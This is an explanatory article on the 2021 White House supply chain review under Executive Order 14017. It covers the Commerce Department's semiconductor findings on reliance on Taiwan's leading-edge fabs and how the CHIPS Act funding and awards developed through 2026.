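# The National Economic Council and the 2021 White House Review of the Semiconductor Supply Chain

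## How the order set up the review and who ran it

On 24 February 2021, five weeks after taking office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14017, "America's Supply Chains". The order gave four government departments 100 days to find weak points in the supply of four products: semiconductors (computer chips), large batteries, critical minerals and medicines. Two White House advisers, one on national security and one on economic policy, coordinated the work, and the Commerce Department reviewed semiconductors. On 8 June 2021 the White House published the four reviews as a single report of about 250 pages. In its chapter on semiconductors, Commerce warned that the United States depended on Taiwan for the most advanced chips and urged Congress to fund more production at home.

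### Why early 2021

The plan for a supply chain review was older than the chip shortage at car plants, but the shortage made it urgent. In the early months of the pandemic, American hospitals couldn't find enough masks, gowns and gloves, and in July 2020 Biden, then a candidate, promised a government-wide effort to secure supply chains. By February 2021 carmakers were taking workers off their lines because they lacked chips, as Peter Harrell, a White House official for international economics, told reporters on the day Biden signed the order, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). Psaki had already called the chip shortage one of the "central motivations" for the order in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, February 11, 2021* (2021). In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on United States Supply Chains*, Biden (2021) held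 up a chip and compared it to the horseshoe nail in the proverb, whose loss leads to the loss of a kingdom.

### How a chip gets made

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the American chip companies' trade group, divides chipmaking into three stages. Engineers first design the circuit with specialised software. A factory called a fab then prints the design onto a silicon wafer, a thin disc that can hold about a hundred large processors or hundreds of thousands of simple chips. Printing takes hundreds of steps over one to two months, and the industry uses more than 50 kinds of equipment and as many as 300 materials. In the last stage, a packaging company tests the wafer, slices it into chips, encases each in a protective shell and tests it again. Makers of cars, phones and computers buy the finished chips and mount them on circuit boards.

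Advanced packaging is a newer version of that last stage. Engineers connect several chips close together in one unit, which raises performance without shrinking the circuits further.

Some companies, such as Intel, both design and make chips. Many others only design them and hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest foundry. The designer sells the chip, and the foundry earns its money from manufacturing.

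The industry labels each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process. Leading-edge chips come from the newest processes. Mature chips come from older ones and go into cars, industrial machines and weapons. There is no official cutoff between the two, but the association counted logic chips, the main processors in computers and phones, as "highly advanced" below 10 nanometres. A fab making chips at 7 nanometres and below needs lithography machines that can cost $150 million each.

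The 2021 shortage was worst in mature chips. The introduction to the 100-day report, in NDTA's *Building Resilient Supply Chains, Revitalizing American Manufacturing, and Fostering Broad-Based Growth*, traces the shortage to the sudden move to working and learning from home, and says extreme weather in February 2021 made it worse. Those causes don't explain why carmakers suffered so much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), the country's main business lobby, drew on the consultancy Accenture to explain that foundries had invested more in processes such as 7 and 5 nanometres, whose chips sell for the best prices, than in the older processes carmakers rely on. When capacity ran out, nobody could simply move production to another fab.

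A new leading-edge fab would have done little for a stalled car plant. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina M. Raimondo Statement*, Raimondo distinguished "two related crises", a short-term shortage and a long-term challenge to American leadership in chips. Other officials blurred the distinction. At the signing, Biden went straight from idle car workers to the roughly $37 billion he wanted Congress to find for chip production.

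Officials also misjudged how long the shortage would last. On 8 June 2021, Sameera Fazili, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, told reporters that that spring's supply bottlenecks should clear within a few months. In February 2022, the White House's *Executive Order on America's Supply Chains* (2022) reported that the chip shortage was still holding back output, and attributed nearly a third of the previous year's core inflation (inflation without food and energy) to the higher car prices it had caused.

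### What the order required

The National Security Council (NSC), which Congress created in 1947, brings departments together to settle security policy. The National Economic Council (NEC), which President Clinton set up in 1993, does the same for economic policy. Both have staffs in the White House, and neither runs programmes of its own. In 2021 Jake Sullivan led the NSC staff as National Security Advisor, and Brian Deese directed the NEC.

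Section 2 of the order (Federal Register, 2021) assigns coordination to these two officials by their formal titles, Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs and Assistant to the President for Economic Policy. The order never mentions the NEC, and it mentions the NSC only in the title of a presidential memorandum of 4 February 2021, which set out the committee process the two advisers were to use. Formally, then, Deese jointly led a review that used the NSC's committee process.

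Section 3 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 100 days to report on risks in "semiconductor manufacturing and advanced packaging" and recommend policies to address them. Energy had the same task for batteries, Defense for minerals, and Health and Human Services for medicines. Each report went to the president through Sullivan and Deese, who reviewed it and could attach a classified annex. The only document the order required the two advisers to write at this stage was a cover memorandum summarising the findings of all the reports and adding any overall recommendations of their own. Section 5 asked them for one or more further reports after the year-long industry studies, reviewing the previous year's actions and making recommendations.

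The questions are in section 4(c). Biden's order applies that list both to the 100-day reports and to six broader studies of whole industries due a year later. It has eleven headings, and each department had to cover, among other things:

- single points of failure, and links in the chain with only one or two suppliers
- where the key plants are, and what risks come with the location
- goods for which unfriendly or unstable countries are the dominant source
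- substitutes and alternative suppliers
- the skills of the workforce and the need for research
- what allies and partners were doing, after consulting the Secretary of State
- specific recommendations, including changes in the law

Taiwan is a partner of the United States, so the chip review might have missed it if the list had covered only hostile suppliers. But the list also included a question about location, which was much harder to answer without discussing Taiwan.

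Little of this design was new. Harrell said on signing day that the six industry studies would follow the process the Defense Department regularly uses to assess its own suppliers, and the order required the department to update a review that President Trump had commissioned in 2017. The order provided no money, and under section 7 everything in it depended on funds that Congress had appropriated.

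### From the signing to the release

Inside Commerce, the work went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls (the rules on which goods and technologies need a government licence to leave the country). Its Office of Technology Evaluation, which studies defence-related industries, issued the call for public comments on 15 March. The call, *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021), gave the public until 5 April to respond. Most of its questions closely repeat section 4(c). The bureau added some questions specific to chips, including ones on design software and on how a supply failure would affect power grids, artificial intelligence and election security.

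Commerce would have had to study the chip industry even without Biden's order. The defence act for fiscal year 2021, which became law in January 2021, already required the department to assess whether American chip makers could support national defence. In the March notice, the bureau said it would finish the president's report first and then decide what more it needed for the one Congress had required. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published an initial version of that second study in December 2023, drawing on a survey of companies.

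The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments on deadline day. Its members account for 98 percent of the American industry by revenue, so it knew the subject well and stood to gain from subsidies. It argued first against trying to make everything at home. Based on a study it had done with the Boston Consulting Group, it estimated that self-sufficient supply chains in every region would cost at least $1 trillion up front and make chips 35 to 65 percent more expensive afterwards. It conceded that the existing system was fragile, with more than 50 points in the chain at which one region held over 65 percent of the world market. It wanted the government to pay to fill the riskiest gaps. It asked for incentives for fabs and materials plants, more research money, more engineers (through education and immigration) and closer work with allies. It also asked the bureau receiving the comments,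 which administers export controls, to keep those controls narrow and predictable.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote a day later and asked Congress to fully fund the chip programmes that the same defence act had authorized but not funded. It gave priority to leading-edge chips but wanted some support for mature ones too. It also pointed out that the expansions companies had announced covered only wafer production, although packaging and testing capacity was also short. The Commerce Department also held a three-hour online forum on 8 April, open to anyone who registered (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Virtual Forum For Risks In The Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2021).

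The White House also consulted companies directly. On 12 April Sullivan, Deese and Raimondo held an online meeting with executives from 19 companies (UPI, 2021). Mary Barra of General Motors, James Farley of Ford and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet took part, according to Fortune's *In call with CEOs, Biden doubles down* (2021). The Semiconductor Industry Association's *White House Chip Summit Builds Momentum for Federal Investments* lists Intel, Micron, GlobalFoundries, NXP, Samsung and TSMC among the chip makers on the call. Biden joined only "briefly", according to the White House (2021), although news coverage treated the meeting as his. The executives wanted chip makers and their customers to share more information and forecast demand better, and they discussed building more capacity in the United States. Raimondo followed up in May with listening sessions for chip makers and users, which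 she described in a U.S. Department of Commerce statement.

Biden was already asking for $50 billion for chips by the time of the April call, when the review had eight weeks left. The request was part of the American Jobs Plan, his proposal for spending on infrastructure and industry. In June, the 100-day report recommended at least $50 billion, backing a figure the president had chosen before Commerce finished its analysis.

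The White House published the results on 8 June, four days after the 100-day period ended. That morning Sullivan and Deese met twelve Cabinet members, deputies and agency heads in the Roosevelt Room. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021) lists the bipartisan chip funding bill and how the findings supported the American Jobs Plan among the subjects discussed. At lunchtime Fazili of the NEC and Harrell of the NSC presented the results to the press.

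### Who did what

The Commerce Department wrote the analysis of semiconductors, and its Bureau of Industry and Security later stated in its *Notice of Request for Public Comments* that it had led the review. Other agencies gave input through a task force of more than a dozen departments, described in Global Trade Review's *Biden lays out plans for securing supply chains for “key products”*.

The White House set the questions in the president's order. After the four departments answered them, it combined their reviews into one document with a common summary and six joint sets of recommendations, which are separate from the seven recommendations Commerce made for chips alone. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force* (2021) links the joint recommendations to the American Jobs Plan twice, in nearly identical words. It also announces a task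 force on short-term bottlenecks, led by three Cabinet secretaries with support from the NEC and NSC.

It is much harder to establish how the NEC and the NSC split this work, because there is little public record of the NEC's own contribution. Deese is named in connection with the meetings. At the White House briefing on 8 June, Fazili spoke about workers, unions and small businesses, while Harrell spoke about allies and trade enforcement. This may reflect how the two staffs had divided the subject, or only how they divided the briefing. When asked whether related work on cybersecurity was being done separately, Fazili said her appearance with Harrell showed how closely the two councils worked together.

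Eight days later, Fazili and Sree Ramaswamy, a senior policy adviser at Commerce, joined a panel on the report at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank (ITIF, *Biden Officials Discuss White House Supply Chain Report*, 2021). Ramaswamy's slides, *Semiconductor supply chain report and recommendations* (2021), cover the chapter's risks and its seven recommendations but do not mention what anyone at the White House had changed or added.

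## What the semiconductor chapter found about dependence on Taiwan

The Commerce Department divided the chip industry into design, fabrication, packaging (with assembly and testing), materials and equipment, and found weak points in all five. The most extreme was in fabrication, where the world relied on Taiwan for nearly all of its most advanced chips.

### Weak points in the five segments

The United States was strong in chip design. American companies had almost half of world chip sales, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group study that supplied some of the chapter's best-known numbers. The two design risks in Ramaswamy's summary of the chapter are the huge cost of research and the need for access to foundries. Even a company with an excellent processor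 design has nothing to sell if it has no fabs and its foundry stops production.

The chapter reported that the American share of world semiconductor fabrication had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Cost explains much of the decline. Varas and colleagues estimated that building a fab and running it for ten years cost 25 to 50 percent more in the United States than in Asia, and they attributed 40 to 70 percent of that gap to government incentives. According to King & Spalding's *Biden Administration Issues 100-Day Supply Chain Report* (2021), a law firm's note to clients, the White House's 100-day report also named the industrial policies of Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore among those that had hurt American competitiveness, though its criticism of China's was much harsher.

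Taiwan's subsidies may not have been simply a loss for the United States, since they gave American chip designers access to good factories. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a subsidy can help the whole world when its benefits cross borders.

The United States was even weaker in packaging. It lacked plants, materials and know-how, and orders from the military and other non-commercial buyers were too small to sustain investment. Lower wages abroad were a large part of the reason, since skilled factory workers in China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia earned up to 80 percent less than Americans. China and Taiwan together had more than 60 percent of the world's packaging capacity.

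For materials, the chapter listed the wide variety that chipmaking needs, the reliance on foreign suppliers, and the difficulty of obtaining and transporting dangerous chemicals. Varas and colleagues give the example of C4F6, a gas that fabs use to etch memory chips and some advanced logic chips. World sales in 2019 were only about $250 million, and 40 percent of the supply came from Japan. Once a fab has calibrated its process for the gas, it can't switch to another.

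The United States was also strong in equipment, with 41 percent of the world total by value, but the chapter identified American toolmakers' dependence on foreign sales as a risk. It also found a shortage of machines for the smaller wafers that many older fabs use, which could make it hard to expand production of mature chips.

### Risks that cut across the segments

The chapter also identified eight risks that weren't specific to any one segment of the supply chain. They include intellectual property theft and deliberate sabotage of supply, but those most relevant to Taiwan are more ordinary.

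The simplest risk of depending on Taiwan is that its chip supply is easily disrupted. In December 2020, a one-hour power cut at a single Taiwanese fab affected 10 percent of the world's supply of DRAM, the working memory in computers. After an earthquake in 1999 closed Taiwan's main chipmaking park for six days, memory prices tripled. Fabs also need a lot of water, typically two to five million gallons a day, and Taiwan was rationing water in the spring of 2021, as Thomas Shattuck, a research fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, pointed out in the Taipei Times (2021).

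Customer concentration concerns who buys chips rather than who makes them. Less than 20 percent of the world's chips, by sales, went to the United States to be built into products, while about 35 percent went to China. Companies in China and Taiwan made more than 60 percent of the world's consumer electronics, smartphones and PCs, which gave chip companies a good reason to stay nearby. The chapter called this pull "electronics production network effects". A new American fab does not weaken it, and the fab's chips may well be shipped across the Pacific to be built into products.

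The chapter also raised concerns about the supply of obsolete chips. Weapons and industrial machines stay in service for decades, so manufacturers have to keep making the old parts they need, even when there is little profit in it.

The American chip industry also depended on people from abroad, who made up about 40 percent of its highly skilled workers. Around two-thirds of graduate students in electrical engineering and computer science in the United States came from abroad, and more than 80 percent of those foreign students stayed after finishing their degrees. Judging by these figures, immigration rules matter to the industry at least as much as training programmes do.

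### Where the 92 percent comes from

The 100-day report put Taiwanese firms' share of the world's leading-edge chip production at 92 percent. Varas and colleagues found the same figure for a narrower measure, Taiwan's share of the world's 2019 capacity for making logic chips below 10 nanometres, which they calculated from a database of the world's fabs. South Korea had the other 8 percent.

The original figure measures fabs' capacity, not their output, and counts fabs by location, not ownership. The distinction between location and ownership hardly mattered in 2019, when TSMC was the only Taiwanese company working at that level. Its local rival UMC had chosen not to compete there, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023). The distinction matters now that TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, also makes chips in Arizona.

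The American share also depends on the cut-off. Varas and colleagues counted Intel among three companies able to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. They put the United States' share at zero for chips under 10 nanometres, but it would presumably have had a share if they had included 10. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also put American capacity at zero, with the line at 5 nanometres.

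The full breakdown for logic chips is more informative than the headline number:

| Process size | Share of all world chip capacity, 2019 | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10 nm | 2% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 10–22 nm | 8% | 28% | 5% | 43% |
| 28–45 nm | 9% | 47% | 6% | 6% |
| Above 45 nm | 22% | 31% | 10% | 9% |

Chips below 10 nanometres made up 2 percent of the world's capacity, so Taiwan's 92 percent share of them was less than 2 percent of all chipmaking capacity. That small share is very important because it includes the processors in new phones and data centres. But calculations from the table's other rows show that Taiwan had about six times as much capacity in logic chips at 28 nanometres and above, the kind carmakers were short of in 2021. A halt in Taiwan would also stop production of those chips there, which the 92 percent figure does not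 include.

The table leaves out memory. According to CSET, South Korea had half of the world's DRAM capacity, and most of the rest was in Taiwan and China. Measures that combine memory and logic can therefore make South Korea look much more advanced than the table does. The OECD finds that almost 80 percent of South Korea's wafer capacity uses processes from 6 to just under 22 nanometres, mainly because Samsung and SK Hynix make so much memory.

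### What a year without Taiwan would cost

The chapter also borrowed the industry study's scenario of a year-long halt at every foundry in Taiwan. The foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue. Varas and colleagues estimated that device makers would lose $490 billion, about 12 times as much, based on the share of computers, servers, smartphones, car electronics and industrial cameras that relied on chips from Taiwanese fabs. The chapter gave the device makers' loss as up to $500 billion.

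The loss grows because a device usually can't be sold if it is missing a chip. If a $480 phone needs a $40 processor and the foundry fails to deliver it, the foundry loses $40 and the phone maker loses a $480 sale. The phone's price already includes the chip's, so adding the $42 billion to the $490 billion would count some of the money twice.

The $490 billion figure is only a rough estimate of the loss. It counts only device makers' sales, so it leaves out losses to hospitals that can't replace their scanners and cloud companies that can't buy servers. It includes car electronics, but a missing chip can hold up a whole car. Other factors would reduce the real loss, since companies would use their stocks of chips and many customers would buy a phone a year late instead of never.

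Replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. In the original study, these figures apply only to a permanent loss of the foundries, not the one-year halt, although Shattuck's account of the chapter gives the two estimates one after the other. If sales losses continued at the yearly rate estimated for the halt, device makers would lose nearly $1.5 trillion in sales over three years, although the losses would shrink as new fabs opened.

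Varas and colleagues also didn't specify what would stop the foundries, and described the case only as an "extreme hypothetical scenario." An earthquake would damage fabs but leave ports open, while a blockade could shut down undamaged fabs by cutting off the imported materials, equipment and fuel they need.

### The missing war

That omission was Shattuck's main criticism in the Taipei Times on 25 June 2021. He found only one sentence on the subject, a warning that "even a minor conflict or embargo" could cause immediate and major disruption in the United States. He thought this was disappointing in a document that explained chipmaking in "excruciating detail". He wanted it to work through how an embargo or blockade would affect shipping routes and chip supply, and to take the Chinese military threat seriously across the "full spectrum of conflict options". He argued that new fabs would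 take years, so the best way for Washington to protect its chip supply was to keep Taiwan secure.

Interviews with Taiwanese companies for the US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* support his view. The companies were confident that they could handle almost any disruption except armed conflict, which the White House review's semiconductor chapter covered in one sentence.

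Biden's order let each department attach a classified annex, so Commerce may have studied a Chinese blockade in one, and the government would be unlikely to publish the details. But an annex would answer only half of Shattuck's complaint, because he was also writing about public opinion. He thought many Americans might change their minds about defending Taiwan if they understood how far their jobs and daily lives depended on its chips, and they couldn't learn that from a secret document.

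### Would American fabs make supply safer?

Other critics accepted that the United States was vulnerable but doubted that making more at home was the answer. In *Experts React*, a collection of responses from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Reinsch wrote that buying from more places is one of the best ways to make supply resilient. He agreed that the 100-day report showed some understanding of this, but thought its proposals for reshoring and buying American could make resilience harder to achieve and more expensive. His colleague Matthew Goodman thought that allies would have less reason to help secure American supplies if Washington preferred American goods.

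The Wilson Center's *Dependencies in the US Semiconductor Industry* argues that the danger comes from relying on too few suppliers, not from importing itself. In 2023, ten countries each provided at least 5 percent of American chip imports, but far fewer supplied the inputs for making chips.

One of the chapter's two headline numbers is the fall in the U.S. share of global chip manufacturing from 37 to 12 percent. That decline isn't dangerous in itself. If the other 88 percent came from a dozen friendly countries on different continents, an earthquake or a war in one of them would be manageable. The other number is Taiwan's 92 percent share of leading-edge chip manufacturing. That concentration is a risk, and it's a reason to build leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan, whether in Arizona, Japan or Germany.

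The case for Arizona has to rest on something else, such as chips for weapons and critical infrastructure. Varas and colleagues argued for a "minimum viable" American capacity on those grounds and rejected self-sufficiency as far too expensive. Two years later, the Hoover Institution similarly described domestic production as insurance against a Chinese blockade or attack. It accepted that the country would still depend heavily on partners even if the push for domestic production succeeded. It also proposed larger stockpiles of chips, which companies can build much faster than fabs.

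The 2021 shortage is a weak argument for domestic fabs. James Lewis, another of Reinsch's colleagues, blamed it mainly on the car companies. They cancelled their chip orders early in the pandemic, underestimated how quickly demand would return, and had no reserves because they bought parts just in time. They could have made the same mistakes with American suppliers.

### How the shares have changed

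The American share of total capacity has slipped a little further. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), again written with the Boston Consulting Group, put it at 10 percent and forecast 14 percent by 2032, compared with 8 percent if the government had not acted. It also forecast that American capacity would grow by 203 percent over the decade, or roughly triple. The share would rise by only four points because other countries are building too, and the figures imply that world capacity would roughly double. In April 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) still described a possible tripling by 2032. J.P. Morgan projected an American share of around 11 percent of manufacturing for 2025, according to California Insider's *Trump Admin Eyes Semiconductor Tariffs. Here's What to Know*, but that may not be the same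 measure.

The Washington Times (2025) still put Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips at about 90 percent, close to the 2019 figure of 92 percent, without giving a year or process size. The 2019 count was badly out of date by then. The Hoover Institution had listed Intel alongside TSMC and Samsung as able to make chips below 10 nanometres at commercial scale in 2023, and the industry association expected leading-edge production to spread to the United States, Europe and Japan by 2032. ITIF (2025) cites a forecast that the United States will make nearly 30 percent of the most advanced chips by that year.

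*Taiwan at the Core* (2026), published by Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives Taiwan more than 78 percent of the world foundry market. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 92 percent, because the foundry market includes old processes as well as new ones and excludes chips that companies such as Intel make for themselves. TSMC also plans to spend $265 billion in the United States on a total of 12 leading-edge and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Semiconductors* page. Those fabs will raise America's share if production is counted by location, but Taiwan's if it is counted by company.

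Comparing figures from different sources can mislead, even when they cover the same process sizes. The 2021 study put the US share of capacity for 10 to 22 nanometre logic at 43 percent in 2019. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security Regarding Its Section 232* (2025) put the US share of production in that range at 20 percent in 2022. American fabs can't have declined that fast, so most of the difference probably comes from different counting methods.

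Packaging has changed the least. In its December 2023 study for Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security put the American share of assembly, testing and packaging at under 2 percent, and found that American companies had 85 percent of their chips packaged in Taiwan, China, South Korea or Malaysia. ITIF's 2025 figure of under 3 percent is measured by revenue, so it isn't evidence that the American share has grown. The industry association expects China and Taiwan to keep the largest shares through 2032, with some new capacity in Southeast Asia. Leading-edge chips made in Arizona often still have to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, so a blockade would cut them off too.

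## The funding recommendations and the CHIPS Act

The Commerce Department made seven sets of recommendations in the semiconductor chapter, which Ramaswamy listed in the June 2021 slides:

1. Work with industry to ease the shortage, through investment and better sharing of information.
2. Fund the CHIPS provisions of the 2021 defence act.
3. Offer incentives to the industries that supply fabs and those that use their chips.
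4. Help small and mid-sized firms turn research into products.
5. Build a larger and more diverse skilled workforce.
6. Cooperate with allies on chip supply.
7. Protect the American lead in chip technology.

Funding the CHIPS provisions was by far the most expensive of the review's recommendations. It was also the least original, because Congress had already created the programmes and only had to pay for them.

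### What Commerce wanted the money for

The Commerce Department asked for at least $50 billion, according to King & Spalding's *Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging*. The passages reproduced in OODA Loop's *Building Resilient Supply Chains and Semiconductor Manufacturing* show that it wanted to fund mature chips and memory, where Chinese investment was growing, as well as the newest processors. Part of the money would go to research, including a National Semiconductor Technology Center where companies, universities and government could develop and test new chips together.

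New fabs are of limited use if their suppliers can't keep up. The Commerce Department therefore recommended incentives for makers of equipment, materials and gases, and investment in energy and water supply, Supply Chain Dive reported. SEMI, the trade association for those suppliers, was pleased with the recommendations.

A start-up has to prove that its material or design works on real wafers, but it can't build a fab to do so. Companies later told the Commerce Department that they wanted wider access to fabs for research and prototyping, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023). The research centre would have provided some of that access. The White House also wanted existing research grants for small businesses to support more firms in critical supply chains.

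Commerce recommended training workers at home and recruiting them from abroad. The training proposals relied on familiar tools such as community colleges and apprenticeships. To recruit from abroad, Commerce wanted to issue more visas and exempt highly skilled workers from the caps on employment visas.

### Did the review cause the CHIPS Act?

The dates make it hard to credit the review with the funding plan:

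| Date | Step | Chip money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 | The defence act authorizes the CHIPS provisions | None |
| 24 February 2021 | Biden signs the order | Biden seeks about $37 billion |
| By 12 April 2021 | Biden promotes the American Jobs Plan | Biden seeks $50 billion |
| 18 May 2021 | Senate leader Chuck Schumer announces chip funding in a wider bill | $52 billion |
| 8 June 2021 | The White House publishes the review, and the Senate passes its bill | Commerce recommends at least $50 billion; the Senate approves $52 billion |
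| 9 August 2022 | Biden signs the CHIPS Act | $52.7 billion |

The Senate bill grew out of a 2019 proposal by Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, for a large research programme to compete with China, according to the American Institute of Physics. On 18 May 2021, Schumer told the Senate that the bill would now include a "historic $52 billion investment" in chips (Congressional Record, 2021). Of that, $49.5 billion was for the CHIPS provisions, Shepardson (2021) reported the next day. Schumer announced the $52 billion three weeks before the review came out, although OODA Loop later described it as a result of the review.

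Accounts by people involved don't give the review much of a role either. AP's *Bumps, bipartisanship in long fight for semiconductor bill* (2022) draws on interviews with 11 administration and congressional officials but never mentions the review. It begins with an Oval Office meeting between Biden and lawmakers a month into the presidency. The meeting apparently took place on 24 February, the day Biden signed the order, since Representative Michael McCaul issued a press release that day about discussing the CHIPS Act with the president. Gerry Petrella, Schumer's former policy director, doesn't mention the review in Statecraft's *How to Pass the CHIPS and Science Act* and gives much of the credit to congressional committees.

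The review may still have helped. After the Senate vote in June 2021, the bill took another 14 months to become law. Deese and Raimondo, who had helped run the review, led the administration's lobbying, and Raimondo counted about 300 meetings or calls with lawmakers. AP also reports that many White House aides had been briefed on what could happen without the bill, and that losing Taiwan's chips was one of their main fears. The review had given the administration an official account of that danger.

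But the administration could have made the same argument without the review. The best-known numbers came from an industry study, and the shortage was persuasive on its own. By September 2021 manufacturers had an average of five days' supply of chips, down from 40 before the pandemic.

The bill nearly failed in its last weeks because Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, blocked it to pressure Democrats over a separate spending package. He relented after Senator Joe Manchin said he largely opposed that package, and the Senate passed the chip bill on 27 July 2022. Four hours later Manchin announced a deal to support a version of the package.

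Later government reports don't settle how much the review influenced the CHIPS Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) traces the law to the 2021 defence act and to concerns raised by members of Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the review in 2023 and wrote that many of its recommendations had "already seen significant progress". But the bureau is part of the department that wrote the semiconductor chapter, and progress on a recommendation doesn't show that the recommendation caused it. The review probably made it somewhat easier to win support for the bill, but Congress would likely have passed something very similar without it.

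### How the law compares with the recommendations

Congress gave Commerce slightly more than the minimum the department had asked for. *After the CHIPS Act* (Kannan and Feldgoise 2022), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, divides the act's $52.7 billion into $39 billion for manufacturing, $11 billion for research and $2.7 billion for other purposes. The last category includes $200 million for workforce education and $500 million for work with allies.

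The law also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in fabs and chipmaking equipment. The credit isn't among Ramaswamy's seven headings, and companies don't have to compete for it as they do for grants.

None of this could have made the United States self-sufficient. The $50 billion request was a seventh of the $350 billion that the industry study estimated it would cost to replace Taiwan's foundries. This comparison somewhat understates what the money could do, because companies pay most of the cost of a subsidised fab. If grants covered a tenth of the cost, $39 billion could support $390 billion of construction. But the $39 billion also had to pay for memory, packaging and materials, while the $350 billion estimate covered only foundries.

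Foreign companies could apply as long as they spent the money on facilities in the United States, as Harrell had suggested to reporters in June 2021. The law could hardly have worked without them, because Intel was the only American company that could make the most advanced logic chips.

Mature chips received a small share of the awards, although the Commerce Department had asked for support for both old and new processes and Congress had reserved $2 billion for mature chips. By January 2025, about 59 percent of the award money had gone to leading-edge logic, 20 percent to leading-edge memory, and only 10 percent to current-generation and mature chips combined, according to the Congressional Research Service. Carmakers had suffered most from a shortage of mature chips in 2021, so most of the money did little to prevent another such shortage.

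The visa recommendations were not adopted. In December 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated the chapter's workforce heading word for word and again asked for more visas and exemptions from the caps. However, 13 of the first 19 companies to win awards received a total of $293 million for training, under 1 percent of their grants.

### What the money has built

It took Commerce until September 2024 to announce its first final award, more than two years after Biden signed the law. It then hurried, and by the end of January 2025 it had awarded up to $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies. The four largest awards went to these companies:

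| Company | Award, including loans | Changes to its schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | First Arizona fab moved from 2024 to 2025; second moved from 2026 to 2028, then forward to 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Ohio fab moved from 2026 to 2030 |
| Micron | $6.4 billion, after an increase in 2025 | First New York fab moved from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | New fab in Taylor, Texas, moved from 2024 to 2025 in a December 2023 announcement |

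The clearest success is in Arizona, where TSMC makes 4-nanometre chips and Intel began production in 2025 on its newest process, 18A. The United States therefore has leading-edge logic production again, after having no capacity below 10 nanometres in 2019. Micron's New York fab only started construction in January 2026.

Companies gave different reasons for the delays. TSMC said it couldn't find enough people in Arizona who knew how to install fab equipment, and later brought in some specialists from abroad under an agreement with local unions. Micron's plan to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands needed an environmental review. Intel delayed its Ohio project because of market demand, and in July 2025 warned that it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers.

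Demand then changed quickly. TSMC brought its second Arizona fab forward because customers wanted more chips for AI. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran short of capacity. A subsidy can lower the cost of a fab, but companies still decide when to open one based on their orders.

Packaging remains a weak point. The packaging company Amkor won up to $407 million for a plant in Peoria, Arizona, but has moved the start of production from 2027 to 2028. NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success* also lists up to $75 million for Absolics, which is building a plant in Georgia to make a new material for advanced packaging.

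The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026) that Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects by July 2026. Commerce had paid out only $13.1 billion by April of that year. Intel had received $7.865 billion of that, or 60 percent, under special terms.

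For most other companies, Commerce pays after they complete agreed steps such as constructing a building or installing equipment. Eleven companies had completed 24 of these steps by April 2026. All 24 met their contractual deadlines, but only about half met the earlier dates the companies had expected. Another nine steps were running behind those expected dates.

### What changed after January 2025

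President Trump told Congress in March 2025 it should get rid of the CHIPS Act, and said tariffs were a better way to persuade companies to build. His administration kept the programme but set out to renegotiate the deals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said grants of 4 percent or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below that level by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million in its new deal. Samsung's award was still 12.8 percent of its planned investment.

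As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no manufacturing award that the government had publicly cancelled or cut, but GAO counted 14 companies with amended agreements. Some of the amendments dropped requirements to provide childcare. One company delayed two projects by two years so it could add another that would open sooner. GAO doesn't name the company, but the description fits Micron.

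Intel's deal changed the most. In August 2025 the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in return for 9.9 percent of the company. Of that sum, $5.7 billion came from Intel's manufacturing award and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. The government can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent. Intel's chief financial officer said the arrangement was meant to discourage a sale of that business.

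In exchange, Commerce removed the construction and production targets that Intel hadn't yet met. It now counts all six Intel projects as complete, including the Ohio fab that Intel is still building, because Intel has spent enough on eligible costs. The government gained a financial interest in Intel's success but gave up its main way of making Intel finish particular fabs.

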